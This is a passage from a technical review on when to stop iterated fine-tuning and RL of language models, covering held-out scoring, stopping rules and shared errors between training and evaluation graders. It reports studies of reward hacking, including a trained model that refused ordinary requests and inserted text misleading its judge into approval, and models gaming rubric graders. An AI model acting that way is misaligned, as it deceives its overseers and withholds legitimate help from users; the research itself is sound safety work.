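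Let τ = p/n − 1, let s be the variance of the inputs along the signal's direction (it is 1 in all others), let r² be the squared size of the signal and σ² the variance of the label noise. Write q for s/(s + τ), the fraction of the signal that survives one fit. For very large n and p, the prediction error after t rounds is the sum of two terms:

- signal lost: B(t) = r²s(1 − q^(t+1))²
- random error: V(t) = V(t−1)/(1 + τ) + (τr²/s)q^(2t+2), starting from V(0) = σ²/τ + (τr²/s)q²

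The first term grows toward r²s, the error of a model that always predicts zero, while the second shrinks toward zero. The illustration uses twice as many features as examples (τ = 1), with s = 25, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, and its figures are rounded.

| Round | Signal lost | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
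| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 0.11 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 2.21 | 0.06 | 2.27 |

The first rounds halve the random error while erasing little signal. By round 4 little noise is left, and further rounds mostly erase signal. The total error follows a U shape only if signal and noise shrink at different rates. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, both shrink at the same rate, and the total error either only rises or only falls.

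Unlike the theorem's setting, filter-then-fine-tune training has a checker or reward model that supplies outside information every round, which can replace some of what the model loses. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict the round in which a language model will peak, but it does show that a peak doesn't prove the reward is bad.

Small language models trained without a filter behave similarly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes training models on their own output for ten rounds and measuring their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Training one model on all the data worked best only in runs shorter than three or four rounds. After that, its perplexity rose quickly, and dividing the data among several models worked better. Dividing it among four models worked best over the full ten rounds.

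### A new reward model every round

If the reward model is flawed, developers can retrain it during training. Wolf and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning instead of filtering. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each of four iterations, they had the gold model compare new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a fresh reward model on the comparisons, and then trained the language model against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

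In the first iteration, gold reward dropped below zero once the model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point, but in the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between training reward and gold reward narrowed from one iteration to the next, though for most variants the improvement leveled off after the third iteration.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. By the fourth iteration there was four times as much data, so some of the benefit may have come from quantity alone. Wolf and colleagues also tried versions that kept the amount of data constant, and these too did clearly better in the fourth iteration than in the first. Comparisons of recent answers evidently help even when the amount of data doesn't grow, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' reasoning about retrained reward models.

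Restarting each iteration from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust option. Models that continued from the previous iteration overoptimized again in the second iteration, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, despite newer reward models. Their answers had become less varied, which left little for further training to select from. Starting from a blend of earlier models' weights gave steady improvement but did not restore the runs that had overoptimized badly.

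This affects how much harm stopping late does. A developer who restarts every round loses little more than the round that went wrong, while one who continues from the latest model carries the damage forward, and a better reward model may not undo it. Filter-then-fine-tune training with restarts is probably somewhere in between, because a restart resets the weights but keeps the training answers.

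### Sorting the causes of decline

The experiments point to four causes, and only one of them depends on errors in the reward.

| Cause | How it shows | Possible with a correct answer checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the reward | Training reward rises on new prompts while human ratings or another independent measure falls | No |
| Memorizing easy problems | Accuracy rises on training problems and stalls or falls on new ones | Yes |
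| Losing variety | Pass@k falls at large k, sometimes while accuracy rises | Yes |
| Forgetting | Accuracy falls on other tasks | Yes |

The "No" holds when developers care only about final answers. If a checker always judges those answers correctly, its reward is the gold reward, so a fall in accuracy on new problems can't be overoptimization. The decline on MedQA was therefore not overoptimization, and neither was the decline on APPS if its test cases catch every faulty program. A second reward model would not have helped in either case, but testing on unseen problems was enough to reveal the decline.

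The causes also reinforce one another. A model that practices mostly on easy problems stops finding solutions to hard ones, which lowers pass@k and makes the next round's training data even easier. A curve that rises and falls is therefore rarely enough to identify the cause. The best evidence comes from changing one factor, as *R-Diverse* did with repeated questions.

Checkers that compare only final answers make it hard to distinguish exploitation from the other causes. On a four-option question, ten random guesses include at least one correct answer 94 percent of the time. ReST-EM's filter on MedQA would keep that correct guess along with the reasoning before it. Bad reasoning can enter the training data this way and later reduce accuracy itself, even if the checker grades every answer correctly. Lean's checker rejects such reasoning, so the shrinking gains in OptProver are better evidence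 that rounds lose value even when there is almost nothing to exploit.

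## How is a held-out score turned into a decision to stop?

After each round, a developer has one new number, the held-out score of the latest checkpoint, and must either pay for another round or go back to an earlier model. The declines described in the previous section began anywhere from the second round to the fifth, so no fixed number of rounds would have suited every case. The usual procedure is:

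1. Before the first round, choose the held-out prompts, the scorer and the sampling settings, and don't change them afterwards.
2. Score the starting model, which is also a candidate.
3. After each round, save the checkpoint and score its answers to the same prompts, recording the score on every prompt as well as the average.
4. If the average is lower than after the previous round, add one to a count of declines. Otherwise, reset the count to zero.
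5. Stop when the count reaches a limit set in advance (the patience) or the budget runs out, and return the checkpoint with the highest score.
6. Test that checkpoint once on the final test set.

If the scorer became stricter in round 4, the model would seem to get worse even if it hadn't changed, and an easier set of prompts would make it seem to improve. The starting model belongs on the list of candidates because sometimes no round helps, as with STaR on the medical questions.

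Counting consecutive declines can miss a downward trend. Scores of 0.64, 0.62, 0.63, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.60 fall overall, but no two declines are consecutive, so a developer with a patience of two would keep training. Counting the rounds since the best score would end this run sooner.

### Score the answers, not the loss

Validation loss, the traditional measure, is low when the model gives high probability to reference answers, but it can be a poor guide to the quality of the answers the model writes itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, on human-written answers for 16 epochs. Validation loss began to worsen after the first epoch, but reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving with further training. OpenAI therefore chose the checkpoint with the best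 reward-model score on validation prompts.

This reward was truly held out, because the supervised stage did not train against the reward model. It could be used to detect a checkpoint whose answers had become worse, but not faults that the reward model scored as merits. At that stage, however, only the choice among checkpoints favored such faults.

More recent results mostly agree. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), which trains question-answering agents on a stronger model's demonstrations, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, but the checkpoint that solved the most held-out tasks always came from the third epoch or later. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) found that checkpoints chosen by loss were, on average, 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the last checkpoint. Loss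 does sometimes work, as in the programming experiments of *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), where it reached its minimum before the third epoch and the third epoch's checkpoint was the worst of the three on both benchmarks where the researchers tested them.

Filter-then-fine-tune training adds another reason for caution, because if the reference answers passed the filter, a falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at imitating what the filter favors.

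### Prechelt's stopping rules

Prechelt defined three families of stopping rules for ordinary neural networks. Let E(t) be the validation error after epoch t, and E_min(t) the lowest validation error up to that epoch.

- **Generalization loss (GL)** is the percentage by which the error exceeds its minimum so far: GL(t) = 100 × (E(t)/E_min(t) − 1). The rule GL5 stops when this passes 5 percent.
- **Progress quotient (PQ)** divides GL by recent progress in training: P(t) = 1000 × (average training error over the last five epochs / lowest training error in those epochs − 1). The rule PQ2 stops when GL(t)/P(t) passes 2.
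- **Successive increases (UP)** ignores the size of the change. With a check every five epochs, UP2 stops after the error has risen at two checks in a row.

If the scores from the first section (0.58, 0.63, 0.61, 0.64, 0.62 and 0.60) are accuracies, the errors are 0.42, 0.37, 0.39, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.40. GL5 stops after round 3, when the error is 5.4 percent above its lowest value so far, one round before the best checkpoint. GL10 stops after round 6, when the error is 11.1 percent above its lowest value. With one check per round, UP1 and UP2 are the same as the one-decline and two-decline rules already applied to these scores.

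PQ allows validation error to rise while training error is still falling quickly. Suppose GL is 5 percent. If the last five training errors were 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.27 and 0.26, progress is 77 and the quotient is 0.06, well below the threshold of 2 at which PQ2 stops training. If they were 0.262, 0.261, 0.260, 0.260 and 0.260, progress is 2.3 and the quotient is 2.2, so PQ2 stops training.

UP suits a learned reward best because it uses only the direction of change. GL uses percentages, which would change if a constant were added to every score, so it requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Many reward models don't have one. PQ's problem is more serious, because it would delay the stop when it is most needed. Prechelt reasoned that rapid training progress gives the network a chance to repair a temporary loss, but training reward rising while held-out reward falls is the warning sign of overoptimization.

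Prechelt compared 14 of these rules over 1,296 training runs, covering 12 problems and 12 small network designs. The table shows six of the rules, with training time and test error relative to GL2. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule reached the lowest validation error of any of the 14.

| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP2 | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
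| GL2 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP4 | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| GL5 | 2.01 | 0.991 | 77% |
| PQ3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP8 | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Compared with the fastest rule, the slowest ones cut test error by about 4 percent (for example, from 25 percent to 24 percent) but took about four times as long. Most of the extra time was wasted. Under PQ3, training ran on average about three times as long as it took to reach the network that was kept. Prechelt therefore recommends fast rules unless a small improvement is worth a large increase in training time.

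The case for stopping sooner is even stronger with filtering rounds, because each round takes far more compute than an epoch on one of these small networks. The published experiments rarely go past five rounds, which is too few for a patience of eight to end a run. In practice, the choice is between stopping at the first decline and waiting for a second.

### How small a decline can the prompts reveal?

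That choice depends on how much of the measured change is chance. Because every checkpoint answers the same prompts, a developer can subtract the two scores on each prompt and average the differences. The standard error, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out, is then

SE = √(variance of the differences / number of prompts)

Suppose a round of training lowers a model's accuracy over all possible prompts from 70 to 68 percent. The earlier checkpoint alone is right on 11 percent of prompts, the later one alone is right on 9 percent, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. The variance of the per-prompt difference in score is 0.11 + 0.09 − 0.02², or about 0.20. With 500 held-out prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 2.0 points, as large as the decline, so the worse checkpoint would score higher in about one case in six. Using a different set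 of 500 prompts for each checkpoint would raise the standard error to 2.9 points.

These figures are typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is close to √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions. At 70 percent accuracy on 500 questions, that error is also 2.0 points. By Miller's sample-size formula, detecting the two-point decline with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 3,900 prompts.

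Requiring a second decline makes false alarms less likely. The next table shows the chance that one comparison, or two in a row, shows a decline. It assumes a standard error of 2 points for each comparison and independent, normally distributed noise in each checkpoint's score.

| True change per round | One decline | Two declines in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Rises 1 point | 31% | 4% |
| Stays level | 50% | 17% |
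| Falls 2 points | 84% | 69% |

When a model is still improving by a point per round, a developer who stops at the first decline has a 31 percent chance of abandoning it. Waiting for two declines in a row cuts that to 4 percent, but a real fall of two points per round then goes unflagged after two rounds 31 percent of the time, and training continues. On a plateau, the chance of two declines in a row is one in six. It would be one in four if the two comparisons were independent, but both use the middle checkpoint. Three equally good checkpoints can score in six equally likely orders, and only one of these gives two declines.

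Sampling several answers to each prompt is often easier than finding more prompts. When Wang compared training runs that started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from sampling answers. If the same ratio held in the example above, eight answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 2.0 points to about 0.8, and the two-point decline would be fairly clear. The ratio will differ on other tasks, though, and extra answers can't make up for unrepresentative prompts.

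A smooth curve doesn't show that the prompts are representative. If a model always gave the same answer to each prompt, repeated tests on the same prompts would agree, but a different set of prompts might still rank the checkpoints differently. Closely related prompts also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage.

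Chang and colleagues measured how much extra held-out data improves the choice of checkpoint. They took 60 finished fine-tuning runs on mathematics, chose a checkpoint from each by its accuracy on held-out examples, and tested the chosen checkpoints on separate problems. Checkpoints chosen with about 310 examples scored 0.32 points higher than those chosen with 32, but only 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoint, with a 95 percent interval from −0.33 to 0.35. By subtraction, choosing with 32 examples was about 0.3 points worse than using the last checkpoint. In 12 further runs on commonsense questions, it was about 0.8 points worse.

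These runs trained on fixed data with no reward to exploit, so their last checkpoints were seldom bad. Choosing a checkpoint by held-out score can help more when later rounds damage the model. Still, if the held-out set is small, even a sensible selection procedure can do worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

### EvalStop: the two-decline rule in a simulator

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two consecutive declines in a run's evaluation score identify overoptimization. After two such declines, EvalStop ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint. This is UP2 with an evaluation score in place of validation error. The method is meant for a cloud platform where many customers fine-tune models, and ending a failing run frees its processors for another customer.

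The main test simulated 200 training jobs, about 80 percent of them reinforcement learning against a reward model. Of these, 60 percent overoptimized and the rest were healthy. The stopping rules had no access to these labels. Precision is the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimizing, recall is the share of overoptimizing jobs that the rule stopped, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy jobs that it stopped.

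| Rule | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Fixed point, at 50% or 65% of training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The two-decline rule reduced the share of computation used after a run's peak from 34.5 to 26.9 percent. Stopping at a fixed point saved more computation, but only because it ended good runs as well as bad ones.

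Zhang and colleagues' false-positive rates need correcting. They describe 64.5 percent as the share of healthy reinforcement learning runs that the fixed-point rule stops, but the rule stops every such run, so the share must be 100 percent. Their figures are consistent only if the denominator also includes the other kinds of job. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the false-positive rate for two declines is about 2.3 percent, which is still low.

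Changing the patience had a large effect:

| Declines required | Runs stopped | Computation spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 93 | 26.9% |
| 3 | 57 | 32.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 34.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 34.5% |

The reported precision and recall imply that about 92 runs overoptimized. At least 35 of the 127 stops after a single decline were therefore false alarms, and a patience of three failed to stop at least 35 runs that should have been stopped. A patience of four almost never stopped a run because the simulator evaluated each run after every 15 percent of its training and placed the peaks between 55 and 75 percent. That usually left only two or three evaluations after the peak to show a decline.

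Patience therefore has to be set together with the frequency of evaluation. With a patience of two, evaluating every 5 percent of training saved 24.1 percent of the planned computation, every 15 percent saved 9.9 percent, and every 30 percent saved 0.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues don't report false positives for these settings, but more frequent evaluation probably produces more of them, because the true score changes less between evaluations while the noise in each stays the same. In filter-then-fine-tune training, the natural time to evaluate is after each round. Milder filtering needs more rounds to reach the same total selection, so it gives more chances to stop.

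These results all come from artificial curves. The simulator made overoptimizing runs peak and then fall by 0.10 to 0.30, while healthy runs kept improving to the end. Training loss leveled off at about the same time in both, so a rule based on loss was unlikely to distinguish them. The evaluation score was true quality plus independent random noise, so it shared no errors with the training reward. The detector succeeded at finding a large peak that was certain to be visible.

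Real declines can be smaller than the simulated ones. R-Zero's mathematics average, for example, fell by 6.2 points over two rounds, which is less than the smallest simulated fall if the simulator's scores run from 0 to 1. More noise also lowered the detector's recall, from 88.9 percent at a standard deviation of 0.05 to 69.6 percent at 0.12. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is replaying the rule on records of real training runs.

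### Checkpoint choice in recent systems

In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out what speakers imply, using problems that the models wrote themselves. In the reinforcement learning stage, they saved a checkpoint after every update. They then generated a new set of problems, sampled 100 from each of six categories, and removed any that appeared in training. They scored every checkpoint on this set and selected the one with the highest score. The judge that had supplied the training reward also did this scoring, with the same passing threshold.

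Like Gulcehre and colleagues' check on separate sentences, this would expose a model that had memorized its training problems, but not one that had learned to exploit its scorer's errors. Such exploitation is a real possibility, since the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 20 of 100 examples. The chosen models did improve on separate benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 73.4 to 80.5 percent on one of them, so its gains did not come only from exploiting the judge's errors, although an earlier checkpoint might have done better still.

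Park and colleagues broke ties in favor of the later checkpoint because it had absorbed more of the training signal. If overoptimization is the concern, the earlier checkpoint is safer because it has had less opportunity to exploit the judge.

Comparing checkpoints is harder when the training reward itself changes. In *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) improved the prompts of a system that extracts data from chemistry papers, without changing the model's weights. Their scoring rubric gained new criteria as recurring mistakes appeared, so a score of 70 in round 2 could reflect different quality from a 70 in round 5. After the last round, they froze the final rubric and used it to rescore every saved version on held-out papers and choose among them. On 50 other papers, graded with rubrics written by experts, the chosen versions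 scored 2.1 and 3.3 points higher than the versions from the last round.

Freezing the rubric prevents a change of standards from looking like a change in quality. A frozen rubric still misses mistakes that no criterion covers, and the criteria came from the same process that guided training. Each checkpoint was also chosen using only two held-out papers, so luck could easily have affected the choice. Because the final rubric doesn't exist until training ends, it can help choose a checkpoint but can't be used to decide when to stop. A developer who needs to do both could rescore all the earlier checkpoints whenever the rubric changes.

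A stalled score can also be a reason to change the training instead of ending it. In *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a theorem prover by expert iteration on about 3 million problems, keeping only steps from proofs that Lean accepted. When performance leveled off, they had the current model re-solve all the earlier problems, which often gave shorter proofs. They discarded much of this data, including steps that were too easy or needlessly elaborate, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the rest.

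The new model at first scored lower than the one it replaced, then overtook it as the rounds resumed. A developer counting declines across the restart might have stopped just before the improvement, so the count should start again with the new model. Xin and colleagues attribute the plateaus to the prover's reliance on a few styles of proof. The benchmark score alone cannot confirm this, because a prover that had reached the limit of its ability would produce the same flat curve. Retraining helps distinguish the two causes, since only a prover held back by its narrow range of styles should improve afterwards.

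## When does a held-out reward model miss what the training reward model misses?

Every stopping rule in the previous section assumes that the held-out score falls when true quality falls. This assumption breaks when the held-out reward model makes the same mistakes as the training reward model, and how badly it breaks depends on how much the two models have in common.

### How shared error moves the peak

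In the illustrative gold curve from the second section, the gain in gold reward is d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2. Suppose the held-out score follows d − bd². It reflects all the damage from overoptimization if b is 0.25, and only part of it if b is smaller. The difference, (0.25 − b)d², is shared error, meaning credit that the training and held-out rewards both give but the gold reward doesn't. The held-out score peaks at d = 1/(2b).

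| b | Share of damage missed | Held-out peak (d) | Held-out score there | Gold gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 0.15 | 40% | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.125 | 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

If the held-out reward misses a share s of the damage, a developer who stops at its peak keeps a fraction 1 − (s/(1 − s))² of the best possible gain. The developer loses only 6 percent of that gain when s is one fifth, but all of it when s is one half. As s increases, the held-out score at the stopping point rises even though the developer keeps less of the gain.

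With the best-of-4 rounds from the second section, gold reward peaks at about round 4. If b is 0.15, the held-out score keeps rising until round 9. A developer with a budget of eight rounds would see eight improvements in a row and keep the last checkpoint, which has a gold gain of 0.65.

This failure can occur with a single checkpoint, unlike the chance errors that come from picking the highest of several scores. A checkpoint at d = 3.33 would have a held-out gain of 1.67 and a gold gain of 0.56 even if it were the only one evaluated.

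Using more held-out prompts doesn't fix the problem either. Suppose a developer compares the checkpoints at d = 2 and d = 3.33, whose average held-out scores are 1.40 and 1.67. The second checkpoint is worse but scores 0.27 higher on average. If the standard error of the difference is also 0.27, the worse checkpoint scores higher 84 percent of the time. With 16 times as many prompts, it scores higher practically every time, because the extra data removes the noise that occasionally led to the right choice.

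The model gives both curves the same initial slope. But a shared error that raises reward from the start, such as a preference for long answers, would make the held-out curve steeper as well. With a slope of 1.2 and b at 0.25, the held-out peak moves to d = 2.4. Both kinds of shared error delay the stop. A held-out reward can also end training too early, but only if it penalizes something that the training reward correctly rewards.

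### Grades of independence

The signals in this table run roughly from least to most independent of the training reward.

| Held-out signal | What it still has in common with the training reward |
|---|---|
| The same scorer on new prompts | All the scorer's mistakes |
| A second reward model trained on the same preferences | The preference data and usually the pretrained model |
| A reward model trained on a separate half of the preferences | The labelers, their instructions and usually the pretrained model |
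| A reward model built on a different pretrained model | The preference data, unless that differs too |
| An answer checker or test suite | Faults that neither score looks for |
| Fresh human judgment | Whatever impresses people as well as reward models |

The order isn't strict. Developers can combine separate data with a different pretrained model, and nobody has established which of the two matters more. A test suite offers no independence if the training filter runs the same tests. On a mathematics problem, a checker with the right answer is more accurate than a person skimming a fluent solution.

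### Splitting the preference data

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half. They trained assistants by reinforcement learning against reward models built from one half, and tracked the assistants' progress with held-out reward models built from the other. They trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and scored each one with held-out reward models of all seven sizes.

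In every case, the training and held-out scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the held-out score lower. Larger reward models were more robust. The split therefore exposes some exploitation that testing on new prompts alone would miss.

Bai and colleagues used the held-out score to measure robustness and never tested it as a stopping rule. A widening gap between the training and held-out scores is also weaker evidence than a falling held-out score, because the gap can widen while the held-out score is still rising. Random noise in the training reward would be enough to cause this. Bai and colleagues warned that their experiments were inconclusive, since the two reward models might have "correlated robustness failures". When they had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a later training run, the ratings didn't match the reward models' predictions.

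### Changing the pretrained model

The strongest evidence on where shared errors come from is an experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per size.

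The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4 percent on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. The table shows the largest models' average scores for summaries before selection and after one of them had picked the best of 64.

| Scored by | One summary | Best of 64 | Apparent gain |
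|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model that did the selecting | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Others built on the same pretrained model | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Others built on different pretrained models | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The selecting model overstated the gain by 0.53 when measured against reward models with different pretraining, but by only 0.25, or 47 percent as much, when measured against those with the same pretraining. Across two tasks and three model sizes, at the strongest selection tested, this percentage ranges from 27 to 59. A second reward model fine-tuned from the same base is the easiest kind to make, but it seems to miss roughly half or more of the overstatement that changing the pretraining seed would expose. The true overstatement is probably larger still, because all 25 models were trained on the same preferences. These figures measure inflated gains rather than a missed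 peak, since all three averages were still rising at best of 64.

A held-out reward model also misses errors when it is trained on the same preference data as the training reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their reinforcement learning runs with two models. One was a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same preferences. The other was Google's PaLM 2, which had seen none of those preferences and was asked which of two responses was better. The larger T5 model caught severe cases of overoptimization. The average score it gave to assistants trained against the smallest reward models fell from 1.43 to −0.35 as the KL penalty was relaxed. But in the runs that both models scored, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance.

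### What ensembles reveal about common mistakes

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores are combined into one. Developers usually use ensembles to improve the training reward, but ensembles also show how often reward models make different mistakes. If training on the lowest score in the group prevents overoptimization, at least one member must have given lower scores to the answers that the others overrated.

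In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from the same pretrained model, changing only the seed, and measured true quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, taking the lowest of the five scores eliminated overoptimization, even when they had deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models also eliminated it. Averaging the five scores did not prevent overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty.

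This result is encouraging for held-out reward models because different seeds alone produced useful disagreement, but it doesn't guarantee that stopping on held-out reward will work. Taking the lowest of five scores is safe if any one of the five models catches the mistake, whereas a developer with a single held-out reward model needs that model to catch it. The result also has the same limitation as Gao and colleagues' experiment, because the gold model labeled the training comparisons.

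Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. Ensembles helped, particularly when the members had different pretraining, but some faults got past all of them:

- Assistants trained to be helpful began writing lists. The share of answers in list form rose to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data.
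- Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries optimized for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers.

The lists are the most worrying case for anyone planning to split a dataset. The reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the answers no longer resembled the training data. They didn't learn the mistake from a visible bias in their labels, because the human comparisons showed no preference for lists. A reward model trained on a separate half of the comparisons could easily make the same mistake.

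*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point mathematically. As an ensemble grows, training on its average reward approaches training on the members' common mean. The exploitable errors disappear if that mean equals the gold reward, but a bias that every member shares remains however many members there are. Averaging more reward models, like scoring more prompts, removes only the errors that aren't shared.

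### One reward model to train and another to stop

A proposal in an online forum discussion would test early stopping directly. The experimenters would use a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, to produce a limited number of labels, then train two reward models on different samples of those labels. They would use one for training and the other only to decide when to stop, and compare different ways of using the same number of labels. In other versions, the stopping model would learn from altered, adversarial or especially hard examples, so that its mistakes would differ more from those of the training model.

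No published study appears to have run this comparison. Bai and colleagues came closest, but they only tracked the second model's score and didn't use it to decide when to stop. They also didn't check whether the labels would have been more useful in training.

A rough calculation suggests that giving half the labels to a stopping model is worthwhile if that model works. By Aouad and colleagues' rule for the effect of more comparisons, training on 20,000 instead of 40,000 lowers the achievable peak by about 3 percent, while overshooting the peak distance by half loses 25 percent of the gain under the best-of-n curve. But in the shared-error model above, a stopping model that misses a third of the damage still overshoots by half and loses the same 25 percent.

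The experiment would therefore need at least two more conditions. One would train a single reward model on all the labels and stop after a fixed number of rounds, to test whether splitting the labels helps. The other would build the two reward models on different pretrained models, to measure how much of the benefit depends on that difference.

### Judges from other model families

Instead of training a second reward model, developers can use an existing language model from another company to grade the answers. Such LLM judges differ from the training reward model in architecture, pretraining and labels. They still share mistakes with it, especially when they grade an answer without access to the correct one.

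Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers accepted on unseen problems from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent.

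Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. Meta's Llama accepted 48 percent of them before training and 57 percent after, and Google's Gemma went from 76 to 92 percent. Together with the other published rates, these figures imply that Llama's overall acceptance rose from about 54 to 58 percent and Gemma's from about 81 to 93 percent. A developer using either judge as the held-out reward would have seen the reward rise even though the model had not improved.

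Requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree didn't solve the problem. Before training, all three accepted 44 percent of the wrong answers, but would have accepted only 24 percent if their errors had been independent. After training, they accepted 55 percent, compared with 47 percent expected under independence. Adding more judges to the training reward can also make the held-out judge less useful. When Zhou trained directly against the panel, the share of wrong answers accepted by a larger Qwen judge kept out of training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

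The judge's prompt can matter more than the choice of model. When the original Qwen judge had to write down its own answer before using the answer it was grading, it accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers. When it was told only to recompute the result, it accepted 72 percent. Solving the problem first makes the judge's errors depend on its own mathematical ability instead of how persuasive the answer is. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On a programming task, it made the smallest judge slightly worse.

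A judge can also share errors with the training reward because one was trained on the other's outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, and trained chat models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the gold score eventually fell while the training score approached its maximum, which is the usual pattern.

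When the smaller judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, both scores kept rising, but the answers were bad. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from one of these chat models and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that misled the judge into approving. This happened even though the gold judge was much larger than the training judge and was scoring unseen prompts.

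When the training judge was trained by reinforcement learning to match the gold scores without copying the reasoning, the gold score declined as usual. So imitating the reasoning made the training judge agree more closely with the gold judge, but it also removed the decline in gold score that would have served as a warning. The model that taught the training judge is therefore a poor stopping signal. An unrelated judge may also miss the problem, because OpenAI's GPT-4.1 preferred the misleading answers to those of a Gemini model about 90 percent of the time on creative writing.

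### Different judges with the same instructions

Two graders can make the same error because they follow the same rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. One grader scored the model's answers against a rubric during training. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic applied the same rubric for evaluation only.

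With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the training score on test prompts peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it never gave a reason to stop. The held-out panel's score peaked around the middle of training, so it worked as a stopping signal. The panel also showed the model increasingly exploiting the grader. In medicine, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria that the grader had newly credited at the start of training, and 65 percent by the end. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, confirmed the decline in the panel's score, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450.

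Mahmoud and colleagues then tested a stronger training grader, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of medical criteria. This time its score and the panel's rose together, and HealthBench improved through the last checkpoint, so all three measures supported continuing training. But when the panel compared the final medical model with the original, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, and the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't.

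The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent penalized faults. HealthBench also puts most of its weight, 76 percent, on presence, which may explain why its scores didn't reveal the problem. The rubric-free judges could be wrong too, but the faults they found show that changing the grader doesn't fix what the rubric omits. A developer who trains on rubrics should have at least one held-out judge that doesn't use them.

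### Answer checkers and tests

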